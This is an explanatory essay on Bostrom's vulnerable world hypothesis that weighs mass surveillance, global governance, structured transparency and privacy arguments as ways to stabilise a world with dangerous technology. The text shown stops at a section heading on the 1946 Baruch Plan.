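# What could stabilise a world with dangerous technology: surveillance, weaker states, democratic control and defensive technology

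## How technology could endanger civilisation, and what stabilising it means

Global catastrophic risks are events that could kill a large share of humanity or ruin the world economy for years. Asteroid strikes and natural pandemics have always been among them. Nuclear weapons were added in 1945, and other inventions may follow. Researchers also discuss biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing, swarms of killer drones and artificial intelligence. Writers disagree about what would let civilisation live with dangerous inventions if they keep arriving. Some propose worldwide surveillance or a global authority. Others prefer smaller states, democratic control of the most dangerous capabilities, or better defensive technology. Still others argue that economic growth and open inquiry protect people better than any of these.

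The worry that technology could endanger civilisation is old. Bertrand Russell arguably voiced a version of it in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong. But much of the vocabulary of the present debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work at the University of Oxford.

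### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mix of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn one yet to luck rather than careful policy. Humanity cannot put a ball back, because it has no way to un-invent a technology.

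His main illustration is an altered history in which a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass are enough to make a nuclear bomb. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard read in September 1933 that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb built on that idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce.

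Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread it. Even if he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, expelled doctoral students would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, enforcing the ban with informants, house raids and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb.

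The obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is the fissile material, not the cost of energy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000. The American B83 bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars.

A sceptic can reply that if anything so simple were possible, it would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen gives this argument some weight, but thinks it fails for things people design deliberately. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while someone who understands the chemistry or physics can search in the right place.

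### What the hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In its exact form it is conditional: if people go on developing technology, they will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's description of today's world order, and it has three features:

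- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

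The word "anarchic" therefore covers more than the absence of a world government. Even well-run states have not eliminated murder, and they survive that failure because a single murderer can do only limited damage.

The threshold for "devastation" is the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. During the Great Depression, by comparison, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Researchers draw such lines in different places, and the term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*.

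An existential catastrophe is worse than civilisational devastation, because it means human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. A war that killed two billion people would count as civilisational devastation, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom deliberately uses the lower threshold because he is asking what could justify drastic political change. He thinks that even people who distrust state surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. An argument that something could cause civilisational devastation may not show that it could cause an existential catastrophe, though people often confuse the two.

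Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives no date, so survival up to now cannot refute it, and a long run of beneficial inventions is reassuring only to those who expect future inventions to resemble past ones. Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which capabilities that would make ruin near-inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. People's positions on that range, often unstated, largely explain how much political change they will consider.

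### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is the model for what Bostrom calls type 1, in which a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could use that year to make a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last no more than a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

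In Type 2a, a technology gives powerful actors, usually states, an incentive to do something devastating, such as launching a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers were reasonably sure they could hit back after a surprise attack, because enough of their nuclear weapons, notably those on submarines, would survive. Strategists widely credit that assurance with steadying the Cold War. If navies could easily track submarines and nobody could detect a missile launch, whoever fired first would escape more or less unharmed, or at least might believe so. Fear that the other side would strike first could then be enough to start the war, even if neither government were unusually wicked.

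In type 2b, very many people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it, and the harms add up. Bostrom's example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate responds so strongly to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or power station operator would be responsible for the outcome, and each would still have a reason to keep emitting.

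Type 0 is the hidden accident. For example, a high-energy physics experiment might start a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. The estimated chance of this is negligible, so the remaining worry is that the analysis is wrong. Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

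Types 0 and 2a can be hard to tell apart. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If they had found a 1 per cent chance, they might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, and Bostrom would class a resulting disaster as type 2a because rivalry caused it. The disaster would be type 0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even when properly coordinated, because they misjudged the danger.

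### Why a small yearly risk matters

Technology could endanger civilisation even if catastrophe is unlikely in any particular year, because small annual risks accumulate quickly. If the chance is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Chance within a century | Years until the chance reaches half |
|---|---|---|
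| 0.1% | about 10% | about 690 |
| 1% | about 63% | about 69 |
| 2% | about 87% | about 34 |

The physicist and Nobel laureate David Gross applied this reasoning to nuclear war in a 2026 Scientific American interview, *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*. Gross cited twentieth-century expert estimates of a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, put the present figure at 2 per cent, and concluded that a child today has a "mean lifetime" of about 35 years. At 2 per cent a year, 35 years is actually when the chance that war has occurred reaches 50 per cent, and the mean wait is 50 years. Gross would accept an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, which might give humanity a few hundred years to work on its other problems.

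The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are guesses. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, whom Bostrom also cites, hold that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. There is also little reason to expect the risk to stay constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a burst of very rapid invention would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, though new technology can also protect against it.

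Long-run safety depends on the annual risk continuing to fall. An annual risk of 0.1 per cent that never falls adds up to more than 60 per cent within a thousand years and approaches certainty after that. A risk that starts ten times higher but halves every twenty years adds up to only about 25 per cent over the whole of the future. A measure that lowers the risk for only a decade may still be worth having for the time it gains.

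### Four routes to stability

Bostrom calls the world "stabilised" against a given vulnerability when civilisation has left the semi-anarchic condition in a way that prevents the vulnerability from causing catastrophe. The looser term *stabilising factor* covers any social or technical development that makes such a catastrophe less likely. Bostrom lists four theoretical routes to stabilisation: restricting technological development, changing the mix of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

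He expects little from general restrictions on technology. Since "technology" in his sense includes ideas and ways of organising people, a complete halt would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic. If it did succeed, the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support narrower limits, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium by laser. He also favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

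Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks this gives up too soon on addressing the source of the problem. A car may look impossible to repair to someone who doesn't know what each part does, but a mechanic can fix it. In the same way, Ćirković argues, researchers could map the "tech tree" of possible inventions, identify the black balls in advance and avoid drawing them. This objection weakens the picture of blind draws, which Bostrom admits is crude, more than it weakens his conclusion, since he rejects only a general halt to technological development. A reliable map of the easiest ways to destroy civilisation could also help the apocalyptic residual, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can add to risk by spreading such information.

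Changing people's motives does little to reduce type 1 risk, since a few people whose motives don't change may be enough to cause devastation. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new technology would require one person willing to cause devastation, a thousand or a million. Halving their number changes the outcome only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one, which is a small part of a range spanning several orders of magnitude. Ćirković is more hopeful. He suspects that totalitarian rule produces many of these people and that deradicalisation could at least buy time.

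Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half of humanity into a harmful practice, so even doubling people's altruism would help against type 2b in only a narrow range of cases. The prospects are better for type 2a, where a change of attitude in two or three governments could matter greatly. Governments as friendly as those of Finland and Sweden would not frighten each other into a first strike.

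That leaves policing and governance, and which is needed depends on the type of vulnerability. For type 1, states would have to stop individuals before they act, in the extreme case by having everyone wear a monitoring device, which Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon. Type 2a calls for global governance, because domestic policing can't stop two governments from attacking each other. Some cases need both. For example, if one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

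Type 0 fits this scheme least well, because by definition even coordinated, well-meaning people would have made the mistake. Greater caution could help there, provided that less cautious rivals do not go ahead anyway. Bostrom concludes that the two capacities together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. He counts this as a reason to build them, but does not say whether it outweighs the dangers of having them.

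Other writers start from a different view of who is most dangerous, and they favour different remedies.

| Proposed stabilising factor | Vulnerabilities it chiefly targets | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide surveillance and preventive policing | Type 1; some of type 2b | Police stop individuals before they act |
| Global governance | Types 2a and 2b; type 1 where a state will not police its own territory | A common authority holds states to agreements they have reason to break |
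| Smaller and weaker states | Type 2a | Fewer governments can wage a devastating war |
| Democratic control of dangerous technology | Types 2a and 0 | Those who would bear a risk get a say in whether leaders and developers take it |
| Defensive technology first | Type 1; some of type 2a | Attacks do less damage, and striking first pays less |
| Growth and openness | Types 0 and 2b; some of type 1 | Richer societies can afford more safety, and open criticism exposes errors sooner |
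| Restraint in particular lines of research | Types 0 and 1 | Researchers leave the most dangerous inventions unmade, or delay them |
| Change in motives | Type 2a; to a small extent types 1 and 2b | Fewer people and governments want to take the harmful step |

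## The case for worldwide surveillance and preventive policing

Bostrom's case for mass surveillance rests mainly on type 1 vulnerabilities, where a few people, or even one, could devastate civilisation. Suppose somebody posts online an easy way to destroy a city with materials found in most homes. Every government already forbids mass murder and punishes it severely. Bostrom considers the other measures governments might try and describes circumstances in which each would fail, which leaves only catching attackers while they are still preparing.

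### Why the usual safeguards can fail

Governments could try to keep the method secret, but the more people know it, the more likely one of them is to publish it. If 100 scientists have worked out a dangerous result and each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing it, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 0.6 per cent. Some may publish on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, and Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual. A later dispute among scientists over whether to publish research on avian flu drew more attention to some of the results than quiet publication would have done. Bostrom admits that the public record may be misleading, since a successfully suppressed discovery might leave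 no trace in it. But even perfect secrecy cannot stop someone else from making the same discovery.

Controlling materials has helped contain real nuclear weapons, but it could not contain Bostrom's easy nukes. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual, some of whom would go ahead even if certain to be caught. Extra caution in one laboratory does not stop a malicious person elsewhere, and a risk assessment helps only if someone acts on it.

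The remaining option is interception, which would have to be almost perfect for the worst technologies. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is both willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter. One in a million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people is 8,300. If each of them made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9 per cent, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive that if each success destroyed a city. If a single success could kill billions, however, a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,300 would require the police to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. The requirement depends heavily on how many people try, and with only ten attempts the police could miss one in a thousand and still have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all.

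Whether a state could prevent attacks this way depends on how long they take to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. Bostrom thinks that a state that made full use of today's technology could already stabilise a considerable part of the range of type 1 vulnerabilities. His optimism can be tested against the record of mass surveillance and the false alarms it produces.

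Bostrom calls his conclusion a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says its weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, so someone who puts that probability at 2 per cent should give the argument about a tenth of the weight that someone at 20 per cent gives it. The argument also supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. A government that wanted to use the same cameras to enforce drug laws or find dissidents would need a different justification.

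### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with the High-tech Panopticon, a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

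If the software flags something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who carry on after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Encryption would not keep messages private, because the authorities could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

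The design includes some protections for privacy. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens view an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. Another variant puts tags only on people listed as "individuals of heightened concern". This would be far less intrusive but would miss any attacker who wasn't on the list. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system.

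He also suggests that without such a system, frightened governments might imprison anyone they judged, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that the public, after losing a few great cities, would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Universal tags could be a gentler policy than imprisoning people on this basis.

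The cost may not be prohibitive. Bostrom says governments could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, a figure he assumes and does not break down. Monitoring 8.3 billion people at that price would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. That is just under 1 per cent of world output in 2026, which is a little over $120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019, when Bostrom published the paper, the share would have been about 1.2 per cent by the same measure, and below 1 per cent only if output were adjusted for price differences between countries.

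The burden would fall unevenly. A charge of $140 is less than 0.2 per cent of output per head in a country that produces $80,000 per person, and 14 per cent in one that produces $1,000. Leaving poor countries out would let attackers operate there, so rich countries would probably have to pay for much of the system. Bostrom thinks the system could still save money overall if it worked as claimed, because nearly eliminating many crimes would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

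### Building it early and keeping it on standby

Bostrom thinks it would often be too late to start building a surveillance and preventive policing system once a specific danger had appeared. A reliable system would take many years to build, even after winning political support, and there might be only hours or days of warning. For example, a biology laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to cause mass destruction.

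Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. The sensors, software and response teams would be ready, but governments would use them at full strength only when a vulnerability appeared. By his definition, the world would already have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, because that part depends on the capacity for preventive policing, not its constant use.

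A standby surveillance system helps only if people learn of the danger before the worst attack. They might in the easy nukes scenario, where the loss of one city would alert the others. But if the first sign of danger is the release of a pathogen that can kill billions, turning the system on then would be too late to prevent the attack. Standby systems are therefore least useful against the technologies for which the case for surveillance is strongest, and for those the choice may be between permanent monitoring and none.

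Standby also carries some risk of what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when less scrupulous people took power. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That is plausible if the first project's safeguards survive the panic, but if they fail, the equipment for abuse will already be in place. He adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting anyway. That judgement depends on how likely abuse is and whether later generations could reverse it.

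### Is there a right to privacy?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that there is a moral right to privacy, which many people would invoke to reject even a standby system on principle. In their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved for life in small groups and cannot cope with powerful modern technology. They had already predicted, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Their main remedy is to improve people's moral dispositions by biological means, but they also think liberal democracies should be ready to give up privacy to stop terrorists who have weapons of mass destruction.

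Persson and Savulescu's argument in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* depends on defining a right to privacy narrowly, as a right that other people not acquire certain true beliefs about you. Someone who breaks into your house to read your diary violates your property rights, and someone who uses the diary to blackmail you wrongs you in a further way, but neither wrong consists in knowing what the diary contains. They argue that people cannot have a duty not to acquire beliefs, because acquiring a belief is not voluntary. They also point out that the idea of an all-knowing and morally perfect God seems consistent, which it would not be if knowing private facts violated people's rights.

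Persson and Savulescu do accept legal rights to privacy that serve the common good. A state may forbid stalking, for example, because a person who follows someone for a long time probably intends something the victim would not agree to. They compare this with limits on owning weapons, which a state may justify by what some owners would do with their weapons.

Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, objects that the book dismisses privacy in four pages without considering what privacy protects. Privacy lets people do harmless things that others would persecute them for, such as homosexual acts. People under constant observation would also censor themselves. As everyone became more cautious, once-ordinary behaviour would start to look suspicious, and society would become steadily more conformist and unhappy. Sotala thinks this unhappiness might easily outweigh the suffering from even several nuclear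 terrorist attacks.

The comparison is much less persuasive if the attack could kill a billion people. But Persson and Savulescu cannot dismiss the comparison, because they base legal privacy on the common good, and the harms Sotala describes are harms to the common good. If they are right that there is no moral right to privacy, surveillance is no longer forbidden in principle, but a society would still have to decide how much of it is worth having.

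### Dangers that domestic policing does not reach

Surveillance of citizens does little to change a government's own reasons for a first strike, and Bostrom thinks better domestic control could even make type 2a conflicts worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda, and surveillance would strengthen such governments. Surveillance might also help, for instance by making arms-reduction treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom considers the harmful effect at least as plausible if there is no reliable way to settle international disputes.

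For type 2b vulnerabilities, where many small harms add up, governments usually don't need to monitor everyone. Dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so a government can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom's exception is a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join. If a technology made it similarly easy for criminal organisations to expand, governments might need much stronger policing.

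Even for type 1, one country's surveillance protects only against attackers inside that country, so the case for surveillance is partly a case for an authority that can make every state take part.

### Narrower and better-guarded designs

Bostrom suggests starting with the fields that seem most likely to produce a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In biotechnology, governments could track key equipment and materials, monitor scientists inside certain laboratories, check the backgrounds of staff, and require suppliers to know who their customers are. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so fewer people would need their own synthesis machines.

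Measures like these could catch a dangerous employee, or an outsider who tries to buy something suspicious. They would be most useful in the first years after a discovery, when only specialists with the right equipment could exploit it. Once an amateur could do the same work at home with ordinary supplies, the measures would catch very few people. They would also not protect against a black ball from a field that nobody was watching.

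The United States already has a version of this. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess whether staff with access to them are suitable, and federal agencies also vet those staff. Bostrom argues that attackers can still look for a country with laxer rules, and that the controls focus on samples of microbes when information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

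Structured transparency limits what the watchers learn. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a system that enforces rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example. It can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing the other contents, which a human inspector would see on opening it.

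Ordinary information sharing makes this difficult for three reasons, which Trask and colleagues call the copy, bundling and recursive oversight problems:

- Once people have received information, little prevents them from copying or misusing it.
- Useful facts come bundled with others. A surveillance video that shows whether a suspect was in a room also shows everyone else who was there.
- A third party appointed to prevent misuse has to see the information too, and then somebody has to watch the third party.

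Their framework divides the solution into five components. Applied to a surveillance camera, they would work roughly as follows:

| Component | What it would mean for a surveillance camera |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Software checks the footage for signs of an attack without letting anyone view it |
| Output privacy | The alert does not allow its recipient to work out unrelated facts about the people filmed |
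| Input verification | The authorities can confirm that the footage is genuine |
| Output verification | Outsiders can confirm that the software applied the agreed test and no other |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the test without the consent of those entitled to a say |

Cryptography can supply part of this. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows a computer to process data that it cannot read, although even fairly simple tasks still took heavy computation in 2020. Bostrom imagines a system that would need permission from several independent parties to operate, and suggests there may be no fundamental barrier to making it both effective and somewhat resistant to misuse. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

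In principle, such a system could catch whatever the Panopticon could catch, provided its designers knew what to look for. A dog trained to detect explosives ignores a vial of virus. A human officer who can look at everything has the advantage against an unfamiliar kind of attack, which is what a black ball would probably bring. Trask and colleagues don't address which rules a society should choose, and they say the copy problem can never truly be solved.

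Nielsen sets a more ambitious target, provably beneficial surveillance, which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as people have now. Those liberties include many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He uses "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere, since no proof can cover everything that happens in the real world. He offers the idea partly as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if well-meaning people built all the most powerful systems.

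Nielsen is hopeful partly because Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency have, in his view, done surprisingly little harm to individuals, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, so some obvious improvements remain largely untried.

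The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks because Apple, as Nielsen acknowledges, does not have power of life and death over its customers, whereas a preventive police force would need the power to break down doors. He has not yet proposed a design, and until someone does, nobody can say which attackers such a force would catch.

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science fiction writer David Brin argued that cameras will spread whatever the law says, and that people should make sure they can watch the authorities too. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he describes the right to record the police in public as the most important civil liberties matter in thirty years. American courts and the Obama administration declared this right settled law in 2013. Brin calls it the most basic right of "sousveillance", or watching from below.

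Brin's proposal for two-way transparency works better as a check on another surveillance system than as a means of stopping a determined attacker. It could expose officers who abuse their position, and neighbours might notice some preparations that the police had missed. It would do less about someone who works alone indoors, unless the cameras went indoors as well. Making all footage public would also be dangerous, because if a camera recorded a person making an easy nuclear bomb, the rest of the apocalyptic residual could learn the method. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in 2008 that mutual openness does not make people equally powerful, since a citizen who learns a police officer's name still cannot arrest the officer.

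### Is surveillance necessary, or enough?

A more basic objection is that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against a type 1 threat. It may not be necessary because other inventions could remove the danger. For example, cheap vaccines, good protective masks or stronger immune systems might defeat an engineered virus. It may not be sufficient because governments often fail to solve problems well within their power, and the officials who run a surveillance system may care more about keeping their positions than about preventing a pandemic.

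The best reply to the first half is that Bostrom has already assumed the defences fail. A technology counts as a type 1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions. If masks and vaccines are good enough to prevent that, the vulnerability does not exist or no longer exists. He also allows for alternatives to surveillance, since he asks states for surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent malicious use almost perfectly.

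This defends the argument, but only by making part of it true by definition. The disagreement then becomes a factual one about whether attacks so easy and so hard to defend against will ever exist, and for how long. Once invented, a defence also has to be cheap enough to reach nearly everyone. If an attacker can infect people for $5 each, a vaccine that costs $1 a dose may be an adequate defence, but one that costs $500 probably isn't. Interception could still matter a great deal while billions of people wait for their doses, even if the vaccine eventually makes it unnecessary.

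The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Bostrom argues for a capacity for surveillance and preventive policing, but he doesn't show that governments would use it well. There is some reason to think they would, since a ruler has a stronger personal interest in preventing a pandemic that could kill billions than in, say, ending a wasteful farm subsidy. But the same ruler might want to keep the dangerous technology for the state's own use, and surveillance of citizens wouldn't prevent that.

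## The case for moving power from nation states to a global authority

The police answer to a government, so they cannot be relied on to stop that government from starting a war. States would have to accept limits themselves and give up part of their sovereignty, such as the right to decide alone which weapons they hold and when to use them. Some of their power would move to a global body, though the states may stay the same size. "Weakening nation states" sometimes has a different meaning, which is breaking large states into smaller units.

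### Why two frightened states might both attack

The invented scores below show how one government might rate the outcomes when a "safe first strike" is possible and its rival faces the same choice. Destruction scores −100. Even a successful surprise attack scores −10, since Bostrom expects fallout and a worldwide depression to hurt the attacker too. If both governments try to strike, each has an even chance of striking first, so the average score is −55.

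| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Strike, with no authority above the states | −10 | −55 |
| Strike, when an authority imposes a loss of 60 on any attacker | −70 | −115 |

Without a global authority, a government that is sure its rival will wait should also wait. If it instead puts the chance of a rival attack at *p*, waiting scores −100*p* on average and striking scores −10 − 45*p*, so striking is better once *p* passes about 18 per cent. Both governments know that the other can make the same calculation, so a modest suspicion can lead to a war that neither wanted.

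The problem is worse if states can gain from conquest. Bostrom imagines new technology making land or raw materials much more valuable to a conqueror. If a successful first strike scored +5 instead of −10, striking would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and reassurance would no longer help.

An authority that reliably punished attackers would make waiting the better choice for each government whether or not its rival attacked, so neither would need to guess the other's plans. Unreliable punishment would also help. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of escaping the penalty, the average loss would be 30, and a government in the original game would have to think a rival attack more than about 73 per cent likely for striking to make sense.

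Bostrom calls the solution to the nuclear threat "trivial" once effective global governance exists. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send in inspectors, as intrusive as necessary, to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It could also keep its own arsenal in case somebody did. Creating the authority is the hard part, because states must agree to it while they still face the dangers of not having one.

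### Forms the authority could take

A world government would have legal authority over states and probably a monopoly on organised force. A dominant power could instead impose rules on everyone else. Bostrom says that one superpower able to impose a solution in a dire emergency would be enough for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, even if its methods were not fully legitimate.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A world parliament whose largest members ignored its decisions would not be one.

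Creating a singleton could itself be dangerous. A state that expects to lose its independence permanently to a rising rival has a reason to attack first. Once a world government exists, a faction that no outside power could remove might gain control of it. The government might also have to coerce peaceful, well-run countries. Bostrom compares such a country, if it refuses to guard against the worst type 1 threats, to a failed state that harbours pirates.

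Under a treaty with inspections, states remain independent but accept a specific limit, let outsiders check that they comply, and decide together how to respond to a breach. This is easier for states to accept than a global authority, but a powerful state that breaks the treaty may go unpunished.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes an arrangement stronger than an ordinary treaty but without a ruler. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) describes his view that states should stand their weapons down, keep the components apart and slow the steps needed to use them. Several separate authorities would have to consent before anyone could use the weapons. Deudney considers this a more viable way to be safe from them than gathering the world's weapons under one government.

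Two states could, for example, store their warheads hundreds of miles from their missiles, with inspectors from both sides at every site. Preparing an attack would then take days of visible work, so neither government would have to fear a strike within the hour. The danger would return if one side began to reassemble its weapons and the other had to race to catch up. The method is less suited to pathogens, which cannot be stored in separate parts.

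### Is a world authority likely to emerge anyway?

Jebari and Adler argue that some form of global authority will probably develop. They define a "world system of governance" as global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states regard as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state, Deudney's system or a worldwide equivalent of the European Union would all qualify. They find predictions of such a system in three traditions of international relations theory.

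Realists hold that states seek security above all because no power above them can protect them. Nuclear weapons led some realists to conclude that states could no longer protect themselves. In 1947 James Burnham argued that the bomb would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire that controlled all atomic weapons.

Constructivists think shared ideas such as honour also shape what states do. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that individuals and nations want to be recognised as equals so much that they sometimes sacrifice their safety for it. They resist when they are denied this recognition, and their respect means little to those who look down on them. Mutual recognition is therefore more stable, in his view, but only a world state can guarantee it, because otherwise any state could withdraw it. Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years.

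Liberal theorists expect trade to make war more expensive and international institutions to make agreements easier to keep. They also expect democracy to spread, and democracies seldom fight one another. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, whose founders pooled French and German heavy industry to make war between the two countries materially impossible.

These are the predictions of individual theorists, and others in the same traditions disagree, so they are weaker evidence than three rival theories reaching the same conclusion would be. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that international institutions are mainly tools of powerful states, so other states will not entrust their security to them. He also thinks that oceans make it too hard for one country to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and satellites have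 made oceans less of a barrier, but they leave the liberals to answer the first objection. That objection is the more serious one for any authority that states are supposed to join willingly.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that world unity would greatly reduce extinction risk, even though a world government would care more about human survival. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone might have a little over twenty times as much reason to protect humanity, but Thorstad doubts that this is enough if the risk is high. Jebari and Adler answer that the benefit comes mainly from less war and less military rivalry. The payoff table supports them, since the penalty makes both governments wait even though neither cares any more about the other's citizens.

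Jebari and Adler's case that this will happen soon enough is weaker. They note that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, but nearly all of that increase came before 2008. Trade also doesn't always prevent war, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Even two centuries may be too long to wait. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance within 200 years would be about 31 per cent.

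### The Baruch Plan of 1946

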